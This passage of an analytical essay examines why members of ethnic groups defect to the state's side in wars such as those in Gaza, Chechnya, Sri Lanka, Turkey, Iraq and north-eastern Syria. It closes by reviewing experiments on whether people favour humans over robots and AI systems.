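In autumn 2025, Long War Journal estimated that the Popular Forces had 500 to 700 fighters. It put two other groups at about 40 each and a fourth at "tens", for a total of roughly 600 to 900. In December 2025, Shiri put the Popular Forces at about 1,500 members, only about 600 of them armed. In January 2026, the Israeli news site Ynet reported estimates from militia leaders and Israeli and Arab officials that ranged from several hundred to several thousand. In August 2026, Michael Milshtein, a former head of Palestinian affairs in Israeli military intelligence, put the five main groups at several thousand members at most (Milshtein (2026), in *Israel's Gaza militia experiment nears its end*).

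The estimates probably differ partly because some include unarmed members. Even 3,000 members would be about 0.15 percent of Gaza's population. Turkey's village guards were also less than one percent of the country's Kurds, but they far outnumbered the PKK's guerrillas. Nobody suggests that Gaza's militias outnumber Hamas.

Milshtein writes that most commanders and members are identified with Fatah and once served in the PA's security forces. ACLED describes a more mixed group, in which some came from the PA, others were known for crime and aid looting, and most relied on clan ties. The Popular Forces recruited mainly from Abu Shabab's own clan, according to *Yasser Abu Shabab (Popular Forces)*, a profile by the European think tank ECFR.

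Hamas had jailed several of the leaders. Al-Dahini was a PA officer until 2007, then a commander in a small jihadist group, and spent several years in Hamas's prisons. Hossam al-Astal, who leads a militia near Khan Younis, was under a Hamas death sentence for his alleged part in killing a Hamas engineer in Malaysia. Issam Nabahin, another of Abu Shabab's deputies, reportedly fought for the Islamic State in Egypt and had fired rockets at Israel. Hamas sentenced him to death for killing a policeman, and he escaped from prison after 7 October. His record gives some support to Lieberman's accusation about individual members, though NPR could not substantiate it for the group.

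Such men had little to hope for under Hamas, whatever they thought of Israel. Their defection resembles Staniland's fratricidal flipping, but their feud with Hamas was old. Fatah men were fleeing from Hamas into Israel as early as 2008, and most of the militias' leaders had not been fighting alongside Hamas against Israel when they changed sides. Some also had a more recent grievance. Abu Shabab said his group turned on Hamas after Hamas killed his brother and dozens of others following protests in early 2025.

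The New Arab, which is sharply critical of the policy, reports that from May 2024 the Israeli army and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, also sought out criminals and fugitives as recruits. Money was another motive for joining, though perhaps a stronger one in some areas than others. A source familiar with Gaza described the Rafah groups to Ynet in February 2026 as "more criminal and motivated by money" than those further north.

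### What Israel supplies

According to ACLED, Israel gives the militias weapons, intelligence, training and logistical help, and has sent attack drones to support them in clashes with Hamas. An Israeli reservist quoted by Ynet described escorting a weekly convoy to a militia in Rafah. It travelled late at night with its lights off and carried food, water, cigarettes and sealed boxes that the Shin Bet had loaded. Israel has also flown wounded militiamen to its hospitals.

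Al-Astal described a slightly different arrangement, telling Sky News that he bought his rifles on the black market from former Hamas fighters, while ammunition and vehicles came through an Israeli-controlled crossing (van der Merwe, Doak and Alkhaldi (2025), in *Revealed*). His base was less than 700 metres from an Israeli outpost, and about 30 families lived there. He said their children got apples and bananas, while children in the tents on the other side lived on lentils and pasta.

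In return, the militias take risks that Israeli soldiers would otherwise take. They have searched tunnels and drawn Hamas fighters out of them. They can also cross the Yellow Line into areas that the ceasefire closed to Israeli troops. In *Le milizie di Gaza al servizio di Israele*, an investigation for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, Michaeli, Kubovich and Khoury (2026) concluded that the militias had become an operational arm of the army and the Shin Bet.

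An Israeli air force officer who protected one group with a drone told Michaeli and colleagues that he saw its men arrive in pickup trucks, shoot at people, loot every building and set fire to what was left. The United Nations has also gathered information that militiamen coordinated with the army to drive residents from their homes. This behaviour is unlikely to have helped the militias recruit.

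ACLED judged that the groups could not threaten Hamas's existence on their own or replace it politically. They had different social bases and no common leadership, and hostility to Hamas united them more than any political programme did.

### How the militias describe their loyalty

The militias present themselves as Palestinian patriots, using versions of the "ethnic responsibility" argument. When Abu Shabab died, the Popular Forces called him a "heroic shaheed", or martyr, and promised to fight on for "our people who believe in peace". His mourners wrapped his body in a Palestinian flag. Shawqi Abu Nasira, a former PA officer once held in an Israeli prison, said he founded his militia in November 2025 to protect the people from Hamas's crimes.

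Al-Astal told Sky News that he and three other leaders shared a project called "The New Gaza", for a Gaza without Hamas and at peace with everyone. He acknowledged getting supplies through Israel but denied coordinating military operations with it. In April 2025, an Israeli bomb had hit his tent and killed his 22-year-old daughter, who was seven months pregnant. "People accuse me of collaboration," he said, and asked how anyone could say that of a man Israel had bombed. He thought the target was a Hamas member living nearby, and blamed Hamas for hiding among civilians.

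Statements like these are partly meant to attract recruits, and al-Astal's denial of military coordination is hard to reconcile with the Haaretz findings. But he may well sincerely hate Hamas, which had sentenced him to death. The leaders' patriotic language also suggests what they expect other Gazans to care about, and none of them seeks recruits by arguing that Israel is right.

### The stigma of collaboration

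Far more people in Gaza oppose Hamas than appear to support the militias. In spring 2025, 48 percent of Gazans backed the protests against Hamas (Elbaum, *Half of Gazans Support Recent Anti-Hamas Protests, New Poll Finds*). That October, a survey by the same Palestinian polling institute found that 44 percent supported disarming Hamas and 55 percent opposed it (PCPSR's *A Dual Crisis* (2025)). By August 2026, support for Hamas in Gaza had fallen to a third, yet 72 percent of all Palestinians opposed disarming it before a full Israeli withdrawal (PSR's *Public Opinion Poll No (97)* (2026)). These figures show that someone can dislike Hamas and still not want Israel to defeat it, though they do not measure opinion of the militias.

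The Israeli army, which backs the militias, has also devastated Gaza. In the October 2025 survey, 72 percent of Gazans said a family member had been killed or injured.

Clans have publicly disowned the militiamen. The Halas clan, which has clashed with Hamas since 2007, denied any ties to Rami Halas, who leads a militia in Gaza City. The Abu Nasira clan quickly distanced itself from Shawqi Abu Nasira, and the Tarabin called Abu Shabab's death the end of a "black page". These disavowals matter a good deal where men join through relatives, as they did in Chechnya.

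Clans' public disavowals of the militias are weak evidence of private opinion, because a clan that secretly admired the militias might also have disavowed them. Many clan members live where Hamas can retaliate against them, and the Tarabin statement circulated on a Telegram channel linked to Hamas's security forces.

Better evidence comes from people who had less reason to fear Hamas or were already defying it. Major clans backed the 2025 protests despite Hamas's threats, but Milshtein says they largely kept away from the militias. The PA, which governs outside Hamas's reach, has denied any relationship with the militias, although al-Astal says some of his men are still on its payroll. He said the PA denied it because it had enough problems without people learning that it had ties to militias or the occupation.

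A more recent example is Khaled Abu Musbah, a community activist who announced a new armed group in Hamas-held Deir al-Balah in November 2026. In a video he accused Hamas of killings, torture and stealing aid. He insisted that his group was independent of the Israeli-backed ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New anti-Hamas Palestinian militia reportedly active in Gaza*. He may have hoped to deny Hamas a pretext for attacking him, but his accusations had already exposed him to its revenge, so he more likely thought that an Israeli connection would lose him support.

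### The fear of Hamas

Hamas punishes suspected collaborators with death, often without a trial. On 13 October 2025, days after the ceasefire began, its forces shot eight men of the Dughmush family in a Gaza City street. A relative told Amnesty International (2026) that the men had surrendered on a promise of a fair trial and were killed two hours later. Family members denied that the men were collaborators, and some said Hamas officials had since phoned to apologise and suggested that some of the killings were mistakes.

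Amnesty also cites a UN inquiry that identified 249 cases of extrajudicial execution or severe violence in Gaza between August 2024 and January 2026. Hamas-affiliated forces were involved in at least 60 of them. The total includes victims accused of looting or other crimes, not only alleged collaborators. In June 2026 Hamas publicised several executions to deter planned protests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas deters protests, maintains control in Gaza through public executions*. After an execution on 1 July, accounts linked to Hamas circulated the dead man's full name, which put his children at risk.

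Hamas has also offered leniency. After Abu Shabab's death it gave militiamen ten days to "repent" and turn themselves in. In August 2026 its internal security unit told them that killing their leaders would be their "salvation", and a source in the unit said it had dealt with 17 cases (The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas calls on Gazans to assassinate key figures in Israeli-backed militias*), a small number even if accurate.

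The executions probably undermine these offers. Shiri expected fear of execution to stop many militiamen from surrendering, and the fate of the Dughmush men gave them good reason to be afraid. Hamas may be deterring people from joining the militias while also discouraging existing members from leaving, much as the LTTE did with Karuna's followers.

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of Gazans why they did not join the militias, so the relative importance of stigma and fear is unknown. The two also reinforce each other, because Hamas can more easily execute a collaborator whose clan has disowned him.

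### Dependence on land that Israel holds

All five main groups operate from land under Israeli control. Their locations fit Kalyvas's prediction that collaboration follows control. But an army usually gains collaborators by governing the people who live in an area, and few people still live in the part of Gaza that Israel controls. Most potential recruits live on the other side of the Yellow Line. They have to cross it to join, and any relatives they leave behind remain within Hamas's reach.

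The militias also depend on Israeli troops staying. After the troops left its area in October 2025, the al-Majayda clan, which Hamas had accused of working with Israel, announced that it was handing its weapons to Hamas. Potential recruits to other groups would have to consider whether the same could happen in their area.

This became a more immediate problem in August 2026, when the 15-point framework for the next phase of the ceasefire included Hamas's demand that the militias disarm and their members be barred from Gaza's future security forces. Netanyahu said Israel would not withdraw until Hamas had fully disarmed, while Hamas wanted the militias dissolved first.

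Neither had happened by late November. Israel still held about two thirds of Gaza, so the militias kept their bases (al-Mughrabi, *Israeli military begins a new thrust in Gaza, witnesses say*, 2026). But Netanyahu was only a caretaker prime minister after an inconclusive election, and a rival was trying to form a government without him (AFP, *Israel army launches ground operation in Hamas-controlled area of Gaza*, 2026). Israel had also agreed to let an international stabilisation force into Gaza, according to AP's *Hamas calls for 'genuine ceasefire' in Gaza* (2026).

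Milshtein has compared the militiamen with Israel's former allies in southern Lebanon, thousands of whom fled to Israel with their families when its army withdrew in 2000. He told Ynet that when Israel leaves Gaza, the militiamen will have to flee too, or stay and face arrest or execution.

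## What the cases share and how much ethnicity still counted

What happened to defectors varied widely across the four cases, but they changed sides in fairly similar ways. The table lists Turkey and Iraq separately because their Kurdish recruits fared very differently, even though the two states used similar methods to recruit them.

| | Chechnya | Sri Lanka | Turkey | Iraq | Gaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
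| **Trigger** | Split between nationalists and jihadists; Russia's return in 1999 | LTTE attacks on rival groups and on Karuna's followers | State recruitment from 1985 | State recruitment through tribal chiefs | Old feuds with Hamas; Israeli arms from 2024 |
| **Protector** | Russia, through the Kadyrovs | India, then the Sri Lankan army | Army and gendarmerie | Governments in Baghdad | Israeli army and Shin Bet |
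| **Reward** | Pay, weapons, safety from sweeps | Shelter; later, jobs and political office | Wages; leniency for useful chiefs | Weapons; escape from the Iranian front | Food, weapons, money |
| **Coercion** | Threats to relatives; forced killings | LTTE killings of defectors; abduction of recruits by the Karuna group | Army pressure on villages; PKK attacks on guards and their families | Reprisals by Kurdish nationalists | Executions by Hamas |
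| **Scale relative to the group** | Perhaps 20,000, or 2 percent | A few thousand, or 0.1 to 0.2 percent | About 80,000, under 1 percent | Tens of thousands, probably at least 1 percent | At most a few thousand, or about 0.15 percent |
| **Fate of the defectors** | In power | Some in office, later sanctions and arrests | Still serving, future uncertain | Rejoined the Kurdish side in 1991 | Dependent on Israeli troops staying |

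The percentages are rough. They are based on assumed populations of about a million Chechens in Chechnya and three million Kurds in Iraq in the 1980s, including children and the elderly. The Chechen percentage also depends on Lyall's unexplained estimate of 20,000 defectors. If men of fighting age were a quarter of all Chechens, 20,000 defectors would be about 8 percent of those men.

Even so, most members of each group never fought for the incumbent. Most never fought for the rebels either, because most people in a civil war try to avoid fighting for anyone. In Turkey, for instance, the PKK had fewer full-time guerrillas than the state had village guards. The fact that most people stayed out of the incumbent's forces therefore doesn't show that ethnic loyalty held them back.

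### Conditions in all the cases and in some

In every case the defectors had a protector who was stronger than the rebels, at least where the defectors lived or took shelter. They also gained something material from defecting, even if only a guard's wage or a supply of fruit for their children.

Every group was already divided, too. Chechen nationalists despised the jihadists, eastern Tamils resented northern ones, Kurdish tribes had feuds older than the rebellion, and Hamas had jailed several of the men who later took up arms against it. The incumbents exploited these quarrels but had seldom started them.

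Recruits usually crossed in groups, behind a commander, chief or relative they already knew, which probably made defection much easier. A man who defects alone has to trust strangers and leave his family among people who now consider him a traitor. If his whole clan goes with him, the people whose opinion matters most to him have made the same choice. None of these incumbents seems to have required ordinary recruits to stop thinking of themselves as Chechens, Tamils, Kurds or Palestinians.

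Other conditions were present in only some cases. Deadly fighting between rebels, which Staniland considers the main trigger, explains the Tamil defections well and helps to explain the Chechen ones, but most of Turkey's guards had never belonged to a rebel faction. Voller's account of states that set out to produce defection fits Turkey, Iraq and probably Gaza better than it fits Sri Lanka. Former rebels were the core of the defector militias only in Chechnya and eastern Sri Lanka. Chechnya was the only case in which the incumbent's men systematically took relatives hostage to make rebels change sides.

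### The missing wars

Scholars of ethnic defection study these wars because people defected in them, so the list of shared conditions is weaker evidence about its causes than it looks. Suppose 95 of every 100 ethnic rebellions contain a serious internal feud, and feuds have nothing to do with defection. Someone who picked four wars would still find a feud in all four about four times out of five. Strong protectors would also probably appear in all four whether or not they cause defection, since most governments are stronger than the rebels they face. To learn what causes defection, researchers would need to compare these wars with others in which people had similar feuds and protectors but did not defect.

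The four cases are more useful for ruling out explanations of ethnic defection than for establishing one. The village guards show that people can defect without a split among the rebels, and Iraq's tribal battalions show that an incumbent can recruit defectors without an inclusive ideology.

The cases also include people who had reasons to defect but did not. Most of Karuna's fighters went home, and the large Gazan clans that openly opposed Hamas kept away from the militias. A feud and a willing protector are therefore not enough to make people defect.

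### Whom Afghan villagers would help

Two survey experiments in Afghanistan come closer to measuring how much ethnicity mattered. Both date from 2011, when the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) was fighting the Taliban, a mostly Pashtun Islamist movement. Pashtuns are the country's largest ethnic group, at about 40 percent of the population, followed by Tajiks at about 20 percent.

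A stranger cannot safely ask a man in Helmand whether he supports the Taliban, so the researchers used endorsement experiments. An interviewer describes a policy, such as prison reform, and asks a man how strongly he supports it. Other men, chosen at random, hear the same question but are also told that the Taliban, or ISAF, endorses the policy. Because the groups are random, a difference in support between them reflects what people think of the endorser, without anyone having to say it aloud.

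In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in five mostly Pashtun provinces. Men harmed by ISAF supported it less and the Taliban more, but men harmed by the Taliban did not support ISAF any more than others did. Small aid programmes for ISAF's victims seemed to win back much, but not all, of the lost support.

These Pashtuns were apparently more forgiving of violence when fellow Pashtuns committed it. But ISAF's soldiers were also foreigners and mostly not Muslims, so the difference could come from religion or dislike of occupation as easily as from ethnicity.

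Lyall, Shiraito and Imai (2015), in *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing*, removed some of this ambiguity by comparing Afghan officials with one another. They interviewed 2,700 Pashtun and Tajik men in 100 villages about Guardians of Peace, a real programme that paid civilians for useful tips about insurgents and unauthorised militias. In each village, nine men heard that an ISAF spokesman endorsed the programme, nine heard that a Pashtun police official did, and nine heard that a Tajik police official did. The men said whether they would call the tip line or stop by a police post, whether they believed callers would stay anonymous, and how likely they thought the Taliban were to retaliate.

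Pashtuns were somewhat more willing to take part when the official was a Pashtun. Among Tajiks, a Tajik official raised support considerably, while a Pashtun one hardly raised it. The gap was clearest among Tajik men who had themselves suffered violence, whose average chance of informing, as estimated by a statistical model, was about 5 percent with a Pashtun endorser and about 20 percent with a Tajik one. Lyall and colleagues suggest that Tajiks were more wary because they are a minority and had lived under Taliban rule, whereas tribal loyalties divide the Pashtuns.

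The men's willingness to inform did not depend on which side controlled the village. This fits poorly with Kalyvas's model, which predicts that people will inform where the incumbent can protect them. Control did affect how likely the men thought retaliation was, so they understood the danger. Aid and income also made little difference to their willingness.

The fourfold gap is large, but most of these Tajiks would not have informed even if the official was Tajik. Across the whole survey, the typical Pashtun answer was a refusal and the typical Tajik answer was "unlikely". Something besides the official's ethnicity deterred most people, most likely the risk of being killed.

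The experiment varied who would receive the tip. A Pashtun who preferred to talk to a Pashtun policeman was still considering whether to inform on the Taliban, most of whom were Pashtuns. The result is therefore better evidence about trust, since a villager has more reason to believe a coethnic who promises to keep his name secret. It does not show that people refuse to betray coethnics. Lyall and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that coethnics feel special affection for one another.

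Incumbents go to great trouble to recruit from the rebels' own group partly because civilians can then help the state without dealing with an ethnic outsider. In Chechnya, villagers could help Russia through Chechen militiamen. The advantage Lyall found for coethnic soldiers there is usually attributed to what the soldiers knew, but villagers' willingness to talk to them may also have contributed.

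Both surveys measured attitudes, and an attitude towards a tip line is very different from joining a militia. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, provides some evidence of what Afghans did. It used declassified military records and found that civilians gave the security forces intelligence in response to abuse by insurgents. The men surveyed showed no such wish for revenge.

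The two findings may be compatible. If the Taliban kill someone in a village of a thousand people and two of the victim's relatives go to the police, the army has gained two informers. A survey of 27 men would almost certainly miss them, and would correctly show that opinion in the village had barely changed. An ethnic boundary can therefore keep nearly everyone from collaborating and still fail to protect the rebels.

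### In-group policing

People may also avoid siding with another ethnic group because their own group will punish them if they do. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin set out this idea, which they called in-group policing, in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996). They wanted to know why neighbouring ethnic groups usually live in peace, even though a trader can cheat a customer from the other group and never see him again.

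Within a group, people learn through gossip who has cheated and stop doing business with him. This doesn't work between groups, because the victim may know nothing about the cheat except his ethnicity. In Fearon and Laitin's model, peace can survive in two ways. The first is fear of a spiral, in which the victim's group would retaliate against any member of the cheat's group, so everyone has reason not to cheat. This peace is fragile, since a single misunderstanding can set off a feud. The second is in-group policing, in which the victim's group does nothing and the cheat's own group, which knows who he is, punishes him.

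In an ethnic war, rebels also use their knowledge of their own ethnic group to punish people for helping outsiders. A guerrilla can learn from a cousin that a shopkeeper visited the army post, while a soldier from another region would struggle to learn similar details about a rebel. The LTTE, the PKK and Hamas all killed suspected collaborators from their own ethnic group. Lyall and colleagues add that this knowledge can help the incumbent too, because coethnic officials can more easily tell who had useful information and kept quiet.

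Chechnya is closer to the original model. Clans there watched their own men because they feared collective punishment, and this in-group policing kept Chechens on Russia's side.

The effect of a group's policing of its own members depends a good deal on whether they agree about who the offender is. Where rival factions or clans are both armed, a man one side calls a traitor may have relatives who will defend him. When a chief brings in his entire tribe, almost nobody close to the recruits is left to punish them. Harsh policing can also backfire, as the PKK's killings of village guards sometimes did.

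None of this is essentially ethnic. Communist guerrillas killed informers in villages where everyone had the same ethnicity, and they too relied on neighbours to identify them. Ethnicity helps rebels find informers when it coincides with the networks through which people hear about each other. If fear of punishment alone kept people loyal, an ethnic boundary would be only as strong as the rebels' ability to find and reach the people who crossed it.

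### Defectors who think they never crossed a line

In 2014, separatists backed by Russia seized parts of the Donbas, a region of eastern Ukraine, and claimed to be protecting its Russian-speaking population. The Ukrainian army was too weak to stop them at first, and more than 40 volunteer battalions formed on the government's side (Aliyev 2020, *Is Ukraine a Hub for International White Supremacist Fighters?*). Some of the volunteers were ethnic Russians or Russian speakers from the east, so judged by ethnicity or language alone, they were fighting their own side.

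The defectors said they were defending their group's true values. Aliyev's *The logic of ethnic responsibility and progovernment mobilization in East Ukraine conflict* (2019) calls this "ethnic responsibility". The idea implies that a strong ethnic identity can be a reason to fight coethnics.

Fighters' accounts of their own motives deserve some suspicion. Few people will tell an interviewer that they joined a militia for the money, and someone who has fought his neighbours has every reason to find a principle in it afterwards. Ukraine is also an unusually favourable setting for this argument, because language, ethnicity and citizenship overlapped only loosely in the Donbas. Many people who spoke Russian at home had never thought that this put them on Russia's side, but outside observers assumed it did and were surprised to find them on Ukraine's.

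But defectors elsewhere made similar appeals to their own nation where the ethnic line was much clearer. They included Akhmat Kadyrov, the militia leaders in Gaza and the Tamil parties that worked with the army.

Defection does not necessarily show that ethnicity has lost its hold on people. Kadyrov appealed to Chechens' loyalty to their nation by saying he was trying to save them from annihilation. If he had told them instead that their nation was unimportant, his success would be evidence that ethnicity had lost its hold on them. Surveys are also hard to interpret, because someone who firmly answers that he would never betray his people may join a government militia a year later and feel that he has kept his word.

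An ethnic boundary does less to prevent defection when members of the group disagree about what loyalty requires. A potential defector can switch sides without overcoming his attachment to the group if someone he respects persuades him that the other side of that disagreement has already betrayed it.

### Do local militias help governments win?

Goran Peic's *Civilian Defense Forces, State Capacity, and Government Victory in Counterinsurgency Wars* (2014) is the nearest cross-national test of whether governments that enlist coethnics win more of their wars. Peic studied guerrilla wars between 1944 and 2006 and found that a government was 53 percent more likely to defeat the insurgents if it deployed civilian defence forces, meaning armed residents who guard their own communities.

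This is good reason to think that local recruits are valuable, but it cannot show that their ethnicity is the reason. Many of these forces fought in wars where the sides were not divided by ethnicity. In Peru, for example, peasant patrols helped defeat the Maoist rebels of the Shining Path because they knew the hills and could spot a stranger. A Kurdish guard in his own valley has the same local knowledge and is also a Kurd, and a comparison of whole countries cannot separate the effects of the two.

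The militias' contribution to victory is also uncertain. Villagers are more willing to take a government's rifles when they expect it to win, so some governments may have been able to raise militias because they were already winning. Governments in desperate trouble also raise militias, which would make the true effect larger than it looks.

### The Arabs who left the SDF

Until January 2026, the best example of people serving under another ethnic group was the Kurdish-led army in north-eastern Syria, the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF). After defeating the Islamic State, it went on to govern the Arab-majority provinces of Raqqa and Deir al-Zour. Arabs made up 65 to 70 percent of its fighters, according to Lister (2026), in *Integration or conflict in northeastern Syria?*

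In December 2024 Islamist-led rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad and formed a government in Damascus. A year later most of the SDF's Arabs had still not joined the new government, though many observers had expected them to do so at once. On 10 January 2026 the analyst Aymenn Jawad Al-Tamimi explained why in Middle East Forum's *Why Arab Tribes Haven't Defected From the Syrian Democratic Forces*. Service in the SDF gave them an income and some status and protection, and many believed that the SDF would retaliate against the families of defectors. Waiting also made sense while the SDF and the government were still negotiating. An activist from the area called the calm there "temporary silence". Al-Tamimi doubted that the Arab units would fight for the SDF if the government attacked in earnest.

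Over 17 and 18 January the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) lost about 80 percent of their territory, and Lister writes that their Arab fighters defected to Damascus. The International Crisis Group's *Preventing Further Escalation in Syria's North East* (2026) confirms that Arab parts of the SDF switched sides while residents of Arab towns rose up against it. *Syrian Democratic Forces*, a profile by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), names one of the units that defected, the Al-Sanadid militia of the large Shammar tribe.

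How many people left is less certain. Lister's wording suggests that nearly all the Arabs did. The EUAA cites estimates of about 100,000 fighters in mid-2025 and 50,000 to 80,000 in late January 2026, which would mean 20,000 to 50,000 had left. Yet Al Majalla's *How the US got the SDF to capitulate to Damascus* reports a plan to bring only about 16,000 Kurdish fighters into a new army division. These figures probably count different things, and some may include people who existed mainly on a payroll. It seems safe to say that tens of thousands left.

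Damascus had prepared for this. In September 2025 the president appointed an adviser on tribal affairs, known as Abu Ahmed Zakour, who spent months meeting tribal leaders. Haian Dukhan, an expert on Syria's tribes, says in The New Arab's *How Syria's tribes turned the tide against the SDF* (2026) that this lowered "the political cost of switching sides". FDD's Long War Journal (2026) reported that the defence ministry also called on SDF fighters to defect and told them how. But most of the Arabs switched sides only when the SDF began to pull back, which Dukhan calls "rapid bandwagoning".

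Control explains the timing, because the Arab fighters' ethnicity did not change between 10 and 18 January, but who could pay them, protect them or punish their families did. The SDF had also lost the support of the United States, which now backed Damascus and did not intervene. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Developments in Northeastern Syria* concludes that loyalty to the SDF had depended on outside backing and local calculation, with little political commitment.

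Ethnicity better explains who left. The SDF's Arab units left, while its Kurdish core stayed together and negotiated terms. Kurds had much more to lose from the end of Kurdish self-rule, and many feared the new government, whose forces had reportedly committed atrocities against other minorities in 2025.

The contrast is not entirely fair, however, because the government advanced into Arab areas and deliberately stopped short of Kurdish ones. Most Kurdish fighters therefore never had to choose between staying and leaving as its army approached. Some who did face that choice also left. Al-Tamimi found that in Aleppo, Kurdish fighters from Afrin, a town Turkey had captured in 2018, gave up their weapons in the hope of finally going home.

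It is also debatable whether the Arabs defected when they joined the SDF or when they left it. Turki al-Dhari, a former head of one of the SDF's local military councils, joined the government side soon after Assad fell and called it a "return to the embrace of the revolution". Some Arabs still denounce him as a traitor for having joined the SDF. The argument has since lost its practical importance. Al-Monitor's *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF dissolves as part of integration with Damascus* (2026) reports that the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, announced on 25 August 2026 that it had dissolved as an independent force.

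### What an ethnic boundary costs

The evidence suggests that an ethnic boundary makes defection riskier but seldom prevents it entirely. Someone who crosses it has to trust people who may not trust him, and his own group may punish him or disown his family. Many people will not take those risks, including some who hate the rebels. Others take them because staying put has become more dangerous, or because a protector or a chief has reduced the risks.

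How strongly ethnicity deters people from cooperating across ethnic lines also varies between groups and over time. In the Afghan survey, the deterrent was modest for Pashtuns and strong for Tajiks. Among Arabs in the SDF, the deterrent to serving Kurds grew sharply within a week. Nobody has measured it for the decision to take up arms, a much bigger step than phoning in a tip. These four wars cannot show how often an ethnic boundary holds completely, because people defected in all of them.

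## Whether people favour humans over machines: the experiments

Unlike an ethnic boundary, the line between humans and AI systems puts all people on the same side. If people felt loyal to one another simply for being human, they might refuse to help an AI system against other people, whatever it offered them. Most of the evidence on this possible source of loyalty, the shared-humanity boundary, comes from experiments in which people play games with humans and machines for small stakes.

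### A category, an identity or a norm

Such a boundary could be a category people recognise, an identity they feel, or a norm others enforce. A Tamil in Batticaloa in 1990 knew he was a Tamil. However much or little he cared about that, the LTTE might have shot him for helping the army.

Nearly everyone recognises the category "human", so the ability to tell humans from machines says little about people's loyalty to other humans. The category is also harder to apply when a machine can pass for a person in conversation. How strongly people identify with humanity varies, and psychologists have a scale for measuring it. A norm of loyalty to humans requires people who watch for offenders and can punish them, as ethnic groups do when they police their own members. Laboratory games usually don't include such people.

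### From trivial groups to all of humanity

Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel sorted schoolboys in Bristol into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two abstract painters they preferred. Each boy then divided money among other boys identified only by number and group. The boys tended to favour their own group, although they gained nothing by it. Psychologists call groups formed this way minimal groups. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, note that sorting people by a coin flip or the colour of a name tag can produce the same favouritism.

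If so little is enough to produce favouritism, people should readily favour humans over machines. But an experimenter should also be able to override that preference easily, by putting a human and a robot on the same team and giving them the same name tag.

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common in-group identity model holds that people become less prejudiced when they see two groups as parts of a larger one. In one study that Jackson and colleagues cite, roommates from different ethnic groups were more likely to become friends if they defined themselves by a common human identity. A larger group other than humanity, such as a workplace, might do just as well, and the model does not rule out one that includes machines.

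*All Humanity Is My Ingroup* (McFarland, Webb and Brown, 2012) introduced a scale that measures how strongly people identify with all humanity. Respondents say, for example, how close they feel to people in their community, people in their country and all humanity. In *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity*, Hamer and McFarland write that identification with all humanity predicts concern for global problems, commitment to human rights and prosocial activity.

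The scale compares humanity with smaller human groups, not with machines, so a high score mainly shows that someone cares about strangers and foreigners. Such a person might well extend the same concern to an AI system that seemed able to suffer.

Hamer, Penczek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WEIRD societies*, gave three versions of the scale to 9,807 students in 45 countries in 2022 and 2023. Nationality accounted for only 11 to 18 percent of the variation in scores. Students in India, South Africa and Ghana identified most strongly with humanity. Russia and Israel scored among the lowest on all three versions, and Ukraine on two. This might reflect war, but Germany and Switzerland also scored low on two. Contrary to what the researchers expected, scores were higher in countries with a strong culture of loyalty to close groups such as the family, so loyalty to a small group does not seem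 to rule out attachment to humanity.

The best evidence that this identity can matter when lives are at stake comes from the Holocaust. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* (McFarland, Brown and Webb, 2013) cites studies suggesting that the most common shared trait among non-Jews who took enormous risks to rescue Jews was a sense "of belonging to one human family". But these accounts come from people who had already acted, so they cannot show how many others felt the same and did nothing.

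### Robot teammates and human opponents

When people have robots on their own team and humans on the other, team membership seems to matter more than whether someone is a human or a robot. Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, brought 81 students at New Mexico State University into a laboratory, four at a time, and formed two teams, each with two humans and two robots. Some students met small humanoid robots that spoke English, while others met disc-shaped ones that looked like robot vacuum cleaners and only beeped.

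The teams competed to guess the prices of goods such as couches and watches. After each round, a member of the winning team chose how loud a blast of noise each of the eight players would hear. The students believed that the volumes ran from 80 to 135 decibels, with pain starting at about 120. They also believed that the robots found noise about as unpleasant as humans did. In fact, the computer simulated the other players' moves, and nobody heard anything above 100 decibels.

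The students gave quieter blasts to teammates than to opponents, and to humans than to robots. Fraune reports a partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain, of 0.589 for being on the same team and 0.181 for being human. The students also gave quieter blasts to robot teammates of both kinds than to human opponents (0.235). In earlier experiments, from 2017 onwards, Fraune and colleagues had found the same preference with robots less than a foot tall that had little more than a head and eyes.

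Liking does not explain this, since the students liked robot teammates (5.64 out of 7 on average) and human opponents (5.57) almost equally, although they felt more like part of a group with the robots. The averages in the paper also show that they saw human opponents as more capable of thought and feeling than robot teammates, though Fraune writes the opposite. For the capacity to feel, human opponents scored 5.46 and robot teammates 3.67. The students apparently gave the human opponents louder noise because they were on the other team, despite seeing them as more capable of thought and feeling.

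The design probably exaggerates people's willingness to favour a robot. Each volume could go to only one player, so someone had to get the loudest blast, and sparing a robot meant more noise for another player. The experimenter also presented the noise as just another part of the game. Each team had two humans and two robots, so no student had to side with machines against people.

### How a friendly face changes the result

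Psychologists have disagreed about how people treat machines when there are no teams. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically apply the same social rules to a computer with human-like features as to each other. Brain-imaging studies suggest otherwise, since people playing economic games against a computer show less activity in a region associated with working out what others think than when they play against a person.

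De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, recruited 945 people in the United States and Japan to play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. Participants thought they were playing against either another person or an autonomous machine, but they all faced the same computer script, which refused to cooperate in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. Points earned them tickets for a $30 lottery.

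Each opponent had a virtual face, either typically American or typically Japanese. When the face came from the other culture, participants cooperated 41 percent of the time with supposed humans and 34 percent with supposed machines, a small effect (partial eta squared of 0.01). When the face came from the participant's own culture, the two rates did not differ significantly.

The faces also showed emotions. When a foreign-looking opponent showed joy after both players cooperated and regret after exploiting the participant, people cooperated about as much with machines as with humans. Overall, cooperation with foreign-looking opponents was 45 percent when the face showed these friendly emotions and 29 percent when it showed competitive ones, such as joy after exploiting the participant. That difference is more than twice the gap between cooperation with humans and cooperation with machines.

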